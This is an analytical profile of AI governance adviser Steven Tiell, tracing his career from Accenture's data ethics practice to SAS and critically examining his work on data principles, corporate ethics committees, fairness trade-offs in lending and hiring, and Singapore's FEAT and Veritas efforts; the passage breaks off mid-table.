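# Steven Tiell: from data ethics at Accenture Labs to AI governance advisory at SAS

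## Tiell's career, employers and collaborators

Steven Tiell is a technology strategist who advises companies and governments on using data and artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly. In April 2026, the date of the most recent firm evidence, he was global head of AI governance advisory at SAS Institute, a US data-analysis software company. He was also a nonresident senior fellow at the GeoTech Center, the technology centre of the Atlantic Council, a policy institute in Washington. Earlier he spent at least seven years at the consulting firm Accenture, where he founded and led a practice in data ethics and responsible innovation.

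Tiell took up data ethics in 2013, and by 2016 his job title included the word "ethics", which was early for a large company. In 2019 the philosophers Ronald Sandler and John Basl wrote in Northeastern University's *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* that no data and AI ethics committee still had an established record of working well. Tiell's papers therefore cover corporate AI ethics from near its beginning, and he wrote them as a consultant with clients in mind.

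Data ethics is the study and practice of collecting, combining, using and sharing data in ways that respect the people it affects. It goes further than the older corporate duties of security, which means protecting data against theft and loss, and privacy, which means handling it as regulations require. Customers may still object to a use of their data that meets both duties. In Accenture Labs' *Building digital trust* (2016), Tiell's group gave the example of a fitness company that partners with an insurer and shares its customers' data. The customers had agreed to fitness offers, but might have felt differently had they known that insurance would follow.

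At Accenture, Tiell led a practice the company called responsible innovation, which builds ethical review into the development of products and services so that teams hear objections while they can still change the design. AI governance is a broader and more administrative term for the rules, roles, reviews and records by which an organisation controls how it builds, buys and uses AI. SAS sells software for this and, according to its *AI governance software you can trust*, also sells advice on designing a governance strategy and putting it into effect. Tiell heads the advisory side.

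### Early career

Most of the available information about Tiell's career comes from biographies published by event hosts, employers and the Atlantic Council. People usually write or approve such texts themselves, so agreement among the biographies is weak confirmation. The evidence is better from 2016 onward, because his employers' publications and staff pages give his titles, and the papers document the joint work. The biographies are the only source for his jobs before Accenture, his founding of a discussion series in 2018 and his World Economic Forum fellowships.

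Tiell began his career in high school at a nonprofit internet service provider. Constellation Research's undated profile, *Steven Tiell*, describes him as a founding member of the first such provider in the United States. The Atlantic Council's biography makes the safer claim that he helped operate "one of the nation's first". Soon afterwards he co-founded a web design firm. He also designed and built public safety systems at the defence contractor Northrop Grumman, and headed research and development at Premier Retail Networks, a digital media firm that served retailers.

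Tiell holds a bachelor's degree in computer science engineering and information systems, and later earned an MBA in sustainable management. He then worked at the network equipment maker Cisco, where he led global programmes for Connected Urban Development, the company's work with city governments, and later led its Smart+Connected Communities Institute.

None of the biographies gives a year for any of these jobs. The Atlantic Council places Cisco before his work in data ethics, so before about 2013. It also describes much of his career as aimed at the public sector. The public safety systems and city programmes fit that description, but every employer the Council names except the internet provider is a company.

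### Accenture, DataStax and SAS

His later job titles are easier to establish because they appear in dated publications. These are the two Accenture documents already named, two papers he wrote for the Atlantic Council with his Accenture colleague Lara Pesce Ares (*Principles to Practice* (2022) and *Policy on a Spectrum* (2024)), and the page for SAS's webinar *AI Governance Trends*.

| Date | Title | Employer | Where it appears |
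|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Senior Principal, Digital Ethics | Accenture Labs | Accenture Labs |
| 2019 | Sr. Principal, Responsible Innovation | Accenture | Northeastern University |
| July 2022 | Global lead for responsible innovation and data ethics | Accenture | Tiell and Pesce Ares |
| March 2024 | Vice president for strategy | DataStax | Tiell and Pesce Ares |
| April 2026 | Global Head of AI Governance Advisory | SAS | SAS |

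It is unclear when Tiell joined Accenture. The earliest Accenture publication under his name is the article *The case for data ethics*, which Sandler and Basl cite as a 2015 publication. He argued there that companies face a dilemma because competition pushes them to gather ever more personal data while customers and others ask them for ever finer control over its use. Constellation Research gives his title as "Sr. Principal, Data Ethics". No dated document gives the title in that form, but it probably dates from around 2016.

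In its speaker notes for *The Future of AI Governance*, SAS dates the founding of the Accenture practice to 2018, which fits the change in Tiell's title between 2016 and 2019. SAS also credits him with having "coined" the term responsible innovation for AI. But the phrase was already in use in research policy, where Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten had published *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* in 2013. At most Tiell applied an existing term to AI consulting, and SAS offers no evidence that he was the first to do so.

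Accenture also had a global lead for responsible AI, a separate senior post whose title is easily confused with Tiell's. Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist, appeared under that title at a 2019 event covered by theCUBE, a technology video outlet. VentureBeat's *Dr. Rumman Chowdhury, Accenture* places her job in Accenture Applied Intelligence, the firm's data and AI unit, where she worked with senior executives on technical solutions for explainable and transparent AI. Ray Eitel-Porter held the post after her. The Org's *Ray Eitel-Porter* lists him as managing director for responsible AI in the UK and Ireland and later as a senior adviser to the firm.

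Tiell's practice grew out of research into data ethics and digital trust, and it advised clients on how they develop products and how their executives manage the risks of AI. His job and Eitel-Porter's can't have been sharply separated, since The Org describes Eitel-Porter as a leader in data ethics too. Even so, Accenture's statements about "responsible AI" in these years don't necessarily reflect Tiell's views.

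Tiell left Accenture between July 2022 and August 14, 2023. On the latter date, DataStax, which sells a database as an online service, published his first known work for the company. *The Value of a Generative AI Maturity Model* (2023) is a post about how companies can judge their readiness for generative AI. DataStax's staff page, *Steven Tiell*, credits him with the post and calls him "Vice President of Strategy". SAS later gave his title as "Vice President for AI Strategy", but DataStax's wording is more reliable because DataStax employed him.

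Tiell's move to SAS is harder to date. *Policy on a Spectrum* lists him at DataStax in March 2024, but its author note may have been some months old when the Council published it. He and Pesce Ares had been working on the text since at least August 2023, when they last checked one of the web pages they cite. He was at SAS by February 2026, because a stored copy of his Atlantic Council biography from that month gives his present title. His advisory group is part of a larger organisation for AI ethics, governance and social impact under Reggie Townsend, a SAS vice president, according to SAS's *Reggie Townsend*. The trade publication CXO Insight Middle East has also quoted Tiell under his SAS title, in its coverage of the company's launch of a self-assessment tool.

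It is uncertain whether Tiell still held both posts in late 2026. SAS introduced him as head of the advisory group and a fellow of the GeoTech Center in its *AI Governance Trends* webinar, which first aired on "Tuesday, April 14", a weekday and date that match 2026. There is no sign that he has left either post since then, but no later dated source confirms that he still holds them.

### Fellowships and the Data Salon series

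Tiell was a nonresident fellow at the Atlantic Council's GeoTech Center by August 2021, when Basl, Sandler and Tiell's *Getting from Commitment to Content in AI and Data Ethics* (2021) listed him with that title. Nonresident fellows keep an outside job while writing or speaking under the institute's name. Tiell's three publications from the fellowship were that report, on which he was contributing editor, and the two papers with Pesce Ares on turning general principles into particular decisions. The fellowship gave him a policy audience, but each publication carries a notice that the authors alone are responsible for the analysis and that the Council does not necessarily endorse it.

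His other work with the Center was the Data Salon series of round-table discussions on data ethics. Tiell founded the series in 2018, according to his note in the 2021 report, which describes it as "now a program at the GeoTech Center". That wording suggests that the salons began elsewhere, presumably at Accenture, which became joint host. The Atlantic Council's *GeoTech* page on the series describes sessions led by guests from universities, civil society, business and government. Topics included notice and consent, the history of privacy, indigenous peoples' sovereignty over data about them, and digital identity after the Covid pandemic. Typical questions were what data represents legally and morally, and what its holders owe the people it describes.

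The Atlantic Council's *Event recap* (2020) describes the fourth episode of the series, held on September 17, 2020, on data science and social entrepreneurship. Valeria Budinich of the Legatum Center at MIT spoke with two chief executives, Bevon Moore of Elevate U and Derry Goberdhansingh of Harper Paige. David Bray, then director of the GeoTech Center, moderated and brought in questions from data scientists. Four episodes is few for a series that started in 2018, so the Council probably began counting only when it took on the salons. The salons were a place for discussion, and nobody appears to have used them to draft standards. Their lasting product is a set of written recaps.

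The World Economic Forum, which runs the Davos meetings, gave Tiell two fellowships during his Accenture years. An undated speaker profile, IEEE.tv's *Steven Tiell*, lists them as "Program Fellow for Digital Trust" and "Project Fellow for Responsible Metaverse". SAS refers to both in the past tense. Digital trust is the belief that an organisation is reliable, capable, safe, transparent and truthful in its digital practices. The subject had been central to Tiell's work since the 2016 paper. "Metaverse" was the name then used for shared virtual worlds that people enter through headsets or screens.

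The Forum published reports on both subjects in the relevant period, with Accenture as a partner. In November 2022 the World Economic Forum (2022) announced *Earning Digital Trust*, a report it had written with Accenture, KPMG and PwC. Its theme was that cybersecurity, privacy, ethics and other business functions should work together, because customers will not adopt a technology they find ignores their values. In July 2023 the World Economic Forum (2023) published *Metaverse Privacy and Safety*, produced with Accenture alone. Tiell may well have contributed to both. But neither IEEE.tv nor SAS links either fellowship to a particular publication, and it would be a mistake to treat these reports as statements of his views.

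### Collaborators

Tiell usually published with co-authors, and his share of the work varied a good deal. One exception is *Create an Ethics Committee to Keep Your AI Initiative in Check*, a short piece he wrote alone, which *Harvard Business Review* published on November 15, 2019.

The first group formed around the Data Ethics Research Initiative, which Accenture's Technology Vision team launched to bring its own researchers together with people from more than a dozen outside organisations. The best-known result is *Building digital trust*, which sets out twelve principles for handling data. Its six contributors were Jacob Metcalf of the ethics consultancy Ethical Resolve, Harrison Lynch and Richard Bartley of Accenture, MJ Petroni of the firm Causeit, Aman Ahuja of The Data Guild and Scott L. David of the University of Washington. The paper has no author line, but the last page lists Tiell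 as a contact, next to Lisa O'Connor, who ran Accenture's security research. It is reasonable to credit the principles to Tiell's group, but attributing any single sentence to him is risky because the document doesn't show who drafted which principle.

The division of labour with Sandler and Basl is clearer. Both are philosophers at Northeastern University in Boston, where Sandler directs the Ethics Institute and Basl is one of its researchers. They wrote the 2019 guide to ethics committees, and Tiell was the contact at Accenture, the partner in the project. All three names are on the cover of the 2021 report, but its notes on contributors list Sandler and Basl as the authors and Tiell as the contributing editor. Northeastern University's *New Ethics Institute/Atlantic Council Report on Building AI and Data Ethics Capacity* credits only the two philosophers. The philosophical argument in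 both works is therefore mainly theirs. Tiell helped bring it to business and policy readers, and he used it in his own later papers.

Pesce Ares is Tiell's equal co-author on the 2022 and 2024 papers. She studied public policy at New York University and worked in responsible innovation at Accenture, where she had also written for the firm's annual technology trends forecast. By the time of the 2024 paper, Tiell had moved to DataStax, while she remained at Accenture. They also credit Beau Cronin, formerly of The Data Guild, and David Danks, who had moved from Carnegie Mellon University to the University of California, San Diego, for policies and ideas in the 2024 paper.

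## Ethics beyond legal compliance: data principles and company ethics committees

Tiell first argued that a company can obey every data law and still treat people badly, so it needs its own ethical controls. The fifth of the twelve principles in Accenture Labs' *Building digital trust* is to always follow the law but understand that it "is often a minimum bar". Tiell also wrote in a short article for the trade magazine *Baseline* that "simply following the law is the lowest bar".

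Tiell's group gave two reasons why legal compliance was not enough. Legislators work more slowly than the companies they regulate, so existing rules often address older risks. Many rules also sort data by status, such as public or private, but the harm depends mostly on what someone does with the data. The paper's example is a dating app whose developers were told to increase the time people spent on it. They found a strong correlation between engagement and users' ethnic and racial biases, and released a matching algorithm that predicted and reinforced those biases. Accenture Labs called this a true story but did not name the company. Nobody stole or leaked any data, so a security team would have had nothing to report.

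### The data supply chain

To find such problems early, Tiell's group divided the life of data into seven steps: acquire, store, aggregate, analyse, use, share or sell, and dispose. It used the term "data discloser" for the person, process or system that the data comes from.

Another of the paper's cases, a smartphone app that detects potholes, shows how a flaw in the first step, data acquisition, can persist through the last. The app uses the phone's accelerometer, a motion sensor, to detect jolts as the owner drives, so a city receives data only from people who have a smartphone and run the app. Storing the readings and aggregating them into one map doesn't fill the gaps. An analyst who counts jolts per street will find most of them where most of the phones are, and a city that uses the count to direct its repair crews will send them there first. Sharing the map with another agency passes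 on the gaps, and deleting the raw readings prevents anyone from checking later what was missing. According to Accenture Labs, the first cities to use the technology gave wealthy communities the most attention, though the paper names no city and cites no source for the case.

The group attached questions to the steps, such as whether disclosers know that they have disclosed data, whether they consented to this specific use, and whether they would be surprised to learn that the data still exists. Most of the questions concern the discloser, which is a weakness because the residents who lost out in the pothole case had disclosed nothing. A team could answer every question about consent well and still repair the wrong streets. It might have caught the fault with the question about what biases have entered the data during processing, but only if it also thought about people who are absent from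 the data.

### The twelve principles

Accenture Labs offered its principles as a starting point from which a company or industry could write its own code. The principles fall into five groups according to what they recommend, and are numbered here as in the paper.

| What the principles ask for | Principles |
|---|---|
| Care for the people affected | Respect the persons behind the data (1); remember that data can include or exclude people (7) |
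| Attention to the data's past and future | Account for later uses (2); keep a history of collection and handling that others can audit (3); don't collect data just to have more (6) |
| Openness with disclosers | Match safeguards to people's expectations (4); explain methods of analysis and marketing (8) |
| Professional standards | Be accurate about one's qualifications and their limits (9); design for transparency and accountability (10) |
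| Company rules | Do more than the law requires (5); submit products and research to ethical review (11); keep governance robust and known to all (12) |

Only the first principle, respect for people, is ranked. It is "the highest priority", and potential harm to people should outweigh other considerations. The other principles can conflict, and there is no rule for resolving those conflicts. For example, a city that wanted to fix the pothole app under principle 7 would probably need more data from poorer districts, but principle 6 is a warning against collecting more.

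The legal scholar Linnet Taylor and the media scholar Lina Dencik (2020) criticised Accenture's principles by name in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics* for placing the duty on the individual data worker and not on the organisation. An employee can then work conscientiously for a company whose business as a whole violates people's rights. Their example is the transfer of Facebook users' data for political targeting in the 2016 US election, where people at both firms involved claimed to have done their own part ethically. The paper drew on interviews and observation at technology firms and policy events between 2014 and 2019.

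This criticism of the twelve principles is too harsh, since the last group in the table addresses leaders and organisations directly. But it holds on one point, because none of the twelve covers whether a company should be in a given line of business at all.

Taylor and Dencik also reported that many of the activists and experts they followed suspected firms of promoting ethics to delay regulation. Northeastern University's guide to ethics committees, which Accenture later sponsored, lends some support to this suspicion. It lists, among the benefits of ethical capacity, the chance to help shape good governance "rather than inviting strict oversight". A company could agree with Tiell that the law is too weak and still lobby against strengthening it.

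### Consent when data is reused

Several of the principles depend on what people agreed to when they gave up their data, and reuse undermines that agreement. The fitness company's customers, for example, had consented to fitness offers before an insurer became involved. Accenture Labs saw this as a general problem, because as data moves along the supply chain, its uses move further from what people originally consented to, often in ways nobody could have predicted at the start. It is hard to see how anyone could give informed consent to such uses.

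The proposed remedy was for companies to make a real effort to renew consent, preferably for each specific application, because combining data from several sources often creates a new context. In the fitness case, the two firms would write to customers before merging any records, explain that insurance offers would follow, and leave out anyone who declined. They would also share as little data as possible and remove identifying details. Removing those details can't replace consent, however. The paper warns that anonymity in large enough datasets is "a myth", because someone who adds further datasets can identify individuals with relative ease.

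Asking for consent again is expensive and makes reusing data less attractive. It also protects only the people whom the company asks. Taylor and Dencik describe an AI system on a production line that measured the average speed at which workers did a task. Workers measured as slower than average lost their jobs. An average looks impersonal until a manager applies it to somebody, and by then it is too late to ask for consent. Someone therefore has to examine how the data is used, regardless of what people have signed.

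### How to build an ethics committee

Principle 11 called for such a review, and in 2019 Sandler and Basl's guide *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* described a standing committee that could carry it out. Tiell saw a committee as one part of a larger effort. In *Northeastern researchers team up with Accenture to offer a road map*, Northeastern University's announcement of the guide, he said that in many cases "ethics translates to culture change" and that companies must first define their values.

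Sandler and Basl had no proven data or AI committee to copy, so they looked to the committees that oversee medical and animal research. In the United States, an institutional review board must approve federally funded research on human subjects before it begins. Regulators introduced these protections after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis studies, in which researchers misled vulnerable people and exposed them to needless harm. Committees on animal research ask whether an experiment will probably yield useful knowledge with the least harm to the animals.

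Committees on embryonic stem-cell research are a closer model for companies, because no federal law requires them. The US government restricted funding for this research in 2001 but issued no rules on its particular ethical problems. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, then convened experts to write guidelines, and research institutions set up committees to apply them.

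From these models Northeastern University's guide derives five decisions for a company to make:

1. Function. A group that advises executives on policy needs a different design from one that rules on individual products.
2. Ethical content. The company names the values it wants to protect, the principles that serve them, and what each principle requires in practice.
3. Membership. The guide suggests technical, ethical, legal and subject-matter experts together with citizens, who can speak for the public. An outside member and a ban on retaliation make it easier to object.
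4. Position and powers. At the weak end, consulting the committee is voluntary and its findings are recommendations. At the strong end, consultation is compulsory and the committee can halt a launch.
5. Procedures. These cover what a team must submit, how the committee votes, whether it publishes dissent, and how outsiders audit it. One suggested audit is to send the committee test cases.

The guide also outlines how a single project would be reviewed. The project team first assesses its own proposal. If the team sees no significant ethical issue, it applies for expedited review, in which one committee member or a small subgroup either confirms that judgement or refers the project to the full committee. If the team thinks there may be a significant issue, the project goes directly to full review. The committee can ask for clarification and then writes an "Ethical Issues Profile", a report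 on its concerns. In this version the committee only advises. A committee with approval powers would approve the project, approve it with conditions, or ask to see it again after changes.

That first self-assessment matters a lot because the people classifying the project also have a deadline to meet. The pothole team could easily have ticked "no significant issue", because road repair sounds harmless and the app collects nothing as obviously sensitive as medical records. The expedited reviewer can catch such a mistake, but only by looking beyond what the team has written.

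### Bias, fairness and recourse

Tiell made his own case for committees in *Harvard Business Review* in November 2019. He argued that executives can't leave fairness to their data scientists, because it isn't a purely technical matter. He described bias as a feature of statistical models, and fairness as something judged by a community's values, which differ between communities. He also wrote that data scientists "must often introduce bias in order to achieve fairness".

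His example was a hiring model that learns from records in which women are under-represented. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the records cover 80 men and 20 women hired in the past, and a data scientist wants each group to count as 50. She gives each man's record a weight of 50/80 = 0.625 and each woman's a weight of 50/20 = 2.5. The weights still add up to 100, but each woman's record counts four times as much as each man's.

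Whether a data scientist adds a bias or corrects one when she weights a company's hiring data to represent men and women equally depends on the standard of comparison. The weighted data misrepresents the company's actual hiring, because the company didn't hire equal numbers. But it may reflect the pool of qualified applicants more accurately than the original data did. If half of those applicants were women, the original records were skewed and the weights correct them. Tiell partly concedes this when he writes that biases against women would emerge from the historic data and that data scientists might introduce bias "to correct for this", since he uses the same word for the problem and the correction.

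A narrower version of his claim holds, in which a company departs from statistical accuracy for the sake of a value. Suppose women made up only 30 of every 100 qualified applicants. Weights of 70/80 = 0.875 for men and 30/20 = 1.5 for women would match that pool. A company that still chose 0.625 and 2.5 would be deliberately exceeding women's share of the pool, perhaps because it believed that earlier discrimination had kept women out. The company can't calculate whether to aim for 30 or 50, which is a good reason to bring the choice to a group with varied views. Weights also have limits that Tiell didn't discuss. If managers had unfairly given women low ratings, weighting women's records by 2.5 would amplify those ratings too.

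Because even a careful model will treat some people wrongly, Tiell wanted companies to offer recourse, a quick and easy way to challenge a result. He thought a company should first explain why, and by what measure, its AI system is better than what it replaces, so that people know what to expect. Someone with a complaint should then be able to reach a responsible engineer or product team, an internal body such as an ethics committee, and an external one such as a regulator. His inclusion of an external body suggests that he was not arguing for self-regulation alone.

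Tiell dismissed "essential governance", light checks that a product team can run with little delay, as a convenient start with limited strategic value. He preferred a committee with diverse members and a stated purpose. But the article doesn't say whether that committee should be able to stop a product, and the 2019 guide leaves the choice to each company.

### Committees without power

The main objection to Tiell's proposal is that a committee without power changes little. Two well-known cases seem to support this objection, Google's council and the board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras. The 2019 guide cites both as examples of what companies were trying, with Google's council as a high-level advisory group and Axon's board as an ethics committee.

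Google's council is the weaker evidence. Walker (2019), the company's head of global affairs, announced it on March 26 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, and added a note on April 4 that Google was ending it. TIME reported that one of the eight members had declined the invitation within a week and that Google staff had petitioned against another. The council thus ended because of disputes over its membership, before it could give any advice that Google might have ignored. In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, the philosopher Justin Biddle and his co-authors Nelson and Olugbade (2025) think it would have achieved nothing anyway, because its members were unpaid outsiders who were to meet four times a year and make recommendations that Google's developers could disregard. That is plausible, but the council lasted only nine days, so the prediction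 was never tested.

Axon's board operated for several years, so we can learn more from it. In May 2022 it voted 8–4 against a limited trial of Taser-armed drones. On June 2, after a mass shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools and other public places. According to Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*, the board had never evaluated that use. Nine of the twelve members resigned. Their chair, Barry Friedman, said that Axon's operating principles had required consultation, as reported in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

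Yet the members who resigned also credited the board with real influence. In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that Axon had kept facial recognition out of its products and withdrawn a tool for collecting social media data. They had joined knowing that they were "advisory only", and for a time their advice worked. The board's vote had not stopped the Taser drone project, but the publicity around the resignations had an effect. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reported that the company had paused the project.

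An advisory board can evidently change a company's decisions, but the company remains free to reverse them, and not all of the gains at Axon lasted. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list, according to *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, an Associated Press story in the Daily Excelsior. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, called the trial "early-stage field research" and not a product launch. Friedman objected that the company was moving ahead without enough public debate or expert vetting.

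Independence doesn't guarantee that an ethics committee will last. Taylor and Dencik describe the ethics committee of DeepMind Health, a Google subsidiary, whose members had signed no confidentiality agreements and could hire their own investigators. The committee publicly questioned whether DeepMind Health could prevent health data from being used for Google's profit. It no longer existed by the end of 2018, and Taylor and Dencik call it "possibly a victim of its own success."

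Research across companies reaches similar conclusions, with some caveats. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), based on interviews with 26 people who work on AI ethics in industry, found that they have "little traditional power". They rely on opportunism and on building standard tools that product teams can reuse. This resembles the light governance Tiell considered second best, and it may be the most they can achieve in their position.

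Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and concluded that all four had visible ethics structures with too little authority to change strategic decisions under competitive pressure. He found less visible conflict at Microsoft than at Google or OpenAI. He worked alone from public documents, without interviews, and selected companies that already had documented controversies or disputes, so his study can't show how common the problem is. Portfolio Adviser's *Boards talking AI but not governing it* summarises a broader review of almost 3,000 companies, in which 40% reported board or committee oversight of AI but only 31% could show a dedicated team or resource for AI governance. These figures cover AI oversight in general, so they are limited evidence of how ethics committees perform.

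Under a test proposed by Biddle and colleagues, an ethics office has power if it helps the company cope with uncertainty, nobody else could easily do its job, and closing it would quickly disrupt the company's main work. An investigator can ask whether the office may refuse a project, whether it has ever done so, and whether other departments comply. Biddle and colleagues call an office that fails the test symbolic, though they grant that it might still do some good. That word may be too strong for some advisory bodies, since Axon's board got facial recognition dropped for several years.

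They say such power comes from customer and public pressure, government pressure, and the demands of people the company needs to keep, such as investors or key staff. This also complicates Tiell's view of the law, which he treated mainly as a minimum that ethics should exceed. Medical review boards can stop a study because the law backs them, and a company that faces penalties for a harmful AI system has a strong reason to listen to its own ethics committee.

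## From general principles to specific decisions: the Atlantic Council papers and Singapore's finance guidance

Tiell's second position is that a principle can't guide decisions until someone works out what it requires in a particular case. Basl and colleagues called adopting a statement of principles the easiest step, and warned that a company that stops there is "ethics washing", or using talk of ethics to hide unchanged behaviour. Tiell only edited their report, but he and Pesce Ares repeated the argument in their own paper a year later, so it is fair to count it among his views.

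Medicine shows how much work the later steps take. Doctors respect patients by asking for their informed consent, which requires that patients receive clear and relevant information, understand it, and decide without undue pressure. Hospitals and review boards then settle the practical details, such as how to inform patients in their own language, which differ between an emergency room and an ordinary clinic. After several decades, hospitals and boards are still refining these details. Basl and colleagues wanted companies to do the same for AI by starting from a value, deriving principles from it, turning those into commitments for one use, and deciding how to check whether they have kept them.

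### Justice and explainability in a loan decision

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a business loan, a model gives her a low score, and the bank refuses her. The bank has publicly promised that its AI will be just and transparent.

Justice rests on people's equal worth and political standing, but it can require different things in different settings. Basl and colleagues thought a private financial firm must at least avoid discrimination and give applicants equal treatment and access. The bank therefore can't hold anything against her that is irrelevant to her suitability for a loan. If it has treated her community unfairly, it may also owe some form of repair. A public benefits agency would have further duties, such as presuming that applicants are eligible and helping them apply.

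A bank that wants to treat groups equally still has to choose how to measure equality. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it tests its model on 100 applicants from each of two groups, and that 50 people in each group would repay. The model is equally accurate for both groups, classifying 80 of each 100 applicants correctly. In group A it refuses 5 people who would repay and accepts 15 who would not. In group B it refuses 15 who would repay and accepts 5 who would not. An applicant who would repay therefore has a 10% chance of being refused in group A (5/50) and a 30% chance in group B (15/50). A real bank would struggle to discover this difference, because it can't observe whether the people it refuses would have repaid.

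The same pattern appeared in COMPAS, software that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. It was about equally accurate for Black and white defendants, but it overpredicted reoffending by Black defendants and underpredicted it by white defendants. Basl and colleagues judged that, in this setting, the kind of error mattered more for justice than overall accuracy. They also noted that a system often can't satisfy several measures of equality at once, so someone has to choose among them. By their reasoning, the bank should probably look first at wrongful refusals, though they did not choose a measure for lending.

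Transparency also has several meanings, and the 2021 report distinguishes four commitments:

- **Interpretability:** experts can work out how the system turns inputs into outputs.
- **Explainability:** the organisation can give people an explanation that justifies the decision.
- **Justified opacity:** the organisation explains why it uses a system that nobody can fully interpret, for example because it is much more accurate.
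- **Auditability:** someone can examine a sample of decisions to see whether the system respects the organisation's values.

For lending, Basl and colleagues called for both interpretability and explainability. The bank needs to know how the model works to make sure its lending is legal, and the applicant needs reasons so that she can judge whether the bank treated her fairly and what to change before she applies again. The bank may understand how the model works and still lack a good reason to refuse her. Its experts might find that the model lowered her score because she had recently moved house, but that justifies the refusal only if moving house is a good reason to doubt that she will repay. Greater accuracy alone would not justify using an opaque model for lending, although Basl and colleagues accept that defence for a low-risk medical diagnostic tool, provided that someone keeps auditing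 the results.

This is much more useful than a promise of fair AI. But Basl and colleagues asked for commitments that are "action-guiding and measurable", and their lending examples are only action-guiding. They recommend explanations and regular audits without saying how large a gap in wrongful refusals an audit should tolerate. They could reasonably argue that no general standard can fit every context, but a worked example supplies a context, so they could have specified an acceptable gap for this one.

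They were firmer on whether to use AI at all, arguing that justice might require trial by jury even if an algorithm could judge guilt more accurately.

### Value spectrums

In a July 2022 brief, Tiell and Pesce Ares offered product teams a lighter tool, the value spectrum, which ranks one of two competing aims above the other with a "greater than" sign. They took the idea from the *Manifesto for Agile Software Development* (2001), whose signatories valued, for example, working software over comprehensive documentation. The brief has fourteen spectrums, covering governance, data, AI and the public sector.

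| Ranked higher | Ranked lower | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise harm | Maximise value | Small slights can become large disadvantages at scale |
| Be trustworthy | Be transparent | Companies can use transparency to distract people |
| Informed, consensual use of data | Exploratory use | Specific consent builds trust and reduces later liability |
| Let data expire | Keep data for ever | Old data loses value while its risks grow |
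| Model a whole population | Model an individual | Grouping customers takes less personal information |

A team facing a design decision asks where each option would fall between the two aims and debates where it should fall. The rankings are examples that a company can change to suit its situation. Tiell and Pesce Ares hoped this approach would let a company trace the features of its products back to its core values.

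The ranking of trustworthiness over transparency is the most questionable of the five. Their examples of trustworthy conduct include answering the phone promptly and training sales agents to respond to privacy concerns. Neither would help the woman whose loan the bank refused if it wouldn't explain why, and without some transparency she can't judge whether the bank deserves her trust. The weaker claim that transparency alone doesn't make a company trustworthy would have been right and more consistent with the 2021 report.

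### When two spectrums conflict

Suppose the bank's product team has to decide how long to keep the records of people the bank has refused, and the law leaves the choice open. The spectrum on expiry favours deleting them early, because the risk of a leak grows the longer the bank holds them.

The spectrum on harm favours keeping the records. Without them, nobody can check whether the model wrongly refused more people from one group, and an applicant who complains has no evidence. Keeping and auditing the records costs money, but the team has agreed to rank avoiding harm above value. A leak would also cause harm, though, so this ranking doesn't settle whether to keep them, and the brief has no rule for choosing between spectrums.

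The team might compromise by keeping full records for a year, while complaints are likely, and then removing names and storing only what auditors need for another three years. That would reduce both risks but not eliminate them. Auditors checking for discrimination need to know each applicant's demographic group, which is among the most sensitive details in the file, and Tiell's group had warned in 2016 that removing names does not make people anonymous.

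The spectrums improved the discussion, though they did not produce this answer. A security engineer who wanted early deletion and a complaints manager who wanted long retention would each have had to address the other's reason.

### What would count as a wrong answer?

Tiell and Pesce Ares wrote that the spectrums "do not prescribe any one correct answer", and that where a decision falls on them matters less than the deliberation behind it. Suppose the same team consults everyone, then decides to keep all the records indefinitely so that the bank can sell expensive loans to the people it refused. If deliberation matters most, it is hard to say what the team did wrong.

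The brief does call one choice correct, but only for companies that already value their stakeholders above their shareholders. For them, Tiell and Pesce Ares wrote, putting harm to individuals before short-term revenue "is always the right choice". A bank that puts its shareholders first isn't bound by this. They set the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a minimum for public bodies, whatever the organisation's own values, but set no such minimum for private firms.

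A private company can therefore go wrong in only two clear ways, by not deliberating properly or by contradicting its own values. This is too permissive, because the company both chooses the values and runs the discussion. The 2021 report was stricter on both points. It called for the communities most affected to help identify what justice requires, whereas the brief mentions only "potentially stakeholder-rich deliberation". It also called for organisations to specify how they would evaluate themselves.

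A team could fix much of this by writing down, before it deliberates, what result would make it reverse its decision. The bank might commit to withdrawing its model if it wrongly refused reliable applicants in one group at more than twice the rate of those in another. In the invented example the rate was three times as high, so the bank would have to withdraw the model, however good the discussion had been.

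The brief also seems hastily edited. Its executive summary repeats that of the 2021 report almost word for word, including a promise of "detailed discussion" of justice and transparency, but the body has only one short paragraph on fairness and another on transparency. The promise was presumably left over from the 2021 report, where readers can find that discussion.

The phrase "existential risk", which appears four times, could also confuse readers. In writing on AI safety it usually means a threat of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of civilisation. Tiell and Pesce Ares mostly meant something smaller. They wrote of existential risks to organisations whose poor governance lets harm spread, to digital companies from their own decisions, and "to the fabric of societies". They did not define the "unprecedented existential risk" in their opening, so a reader could take it more broadly.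 They mentioned genocide as a possible result of unfair technology at scale, but they did not argue in the brief that AI could end humanity.

### The FEAT principles and the Veritas methods

Tiell came closer to measurement through his work with the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator. In 2018 it issued the FEAT principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in the use of AI and data analytics in finance. It developed them with a committee of senior industry partners, according to Fintech News Singapore.

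The principles are general. The first fairness principle, reprinted in ITU's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, is that automated decisions should not systematically disadvantage people "unless these decisions can be justified". The bank with equal accuracy and unequal refusals could report that it had met or broken this principle, depending on which fairness measure it picked. Gradient Institute's *Assessing AI fairness in finance* also notes that the principles give no guidance on which of the many fairness measures to use.

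The central bank set up the Veritas consortium to close this gap. Its first phase, in 2020, dealt only with fairness in credit scoring and customer marketing, according to a central bank official's slides published by Télécom Paris (2021). In February 2022 the consortium, by then 27 firms, published its second set of results, which consisted of five papers and a software toolkit. Four teams divided the work, according to the central bank's announcement, which Mondo Visione republished.

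| Work | Firms responsible | Use cases |
|---|---|---|
| Revised fairness method | Swiss Re, Accenture | Predicting risk in insurance underwriting |
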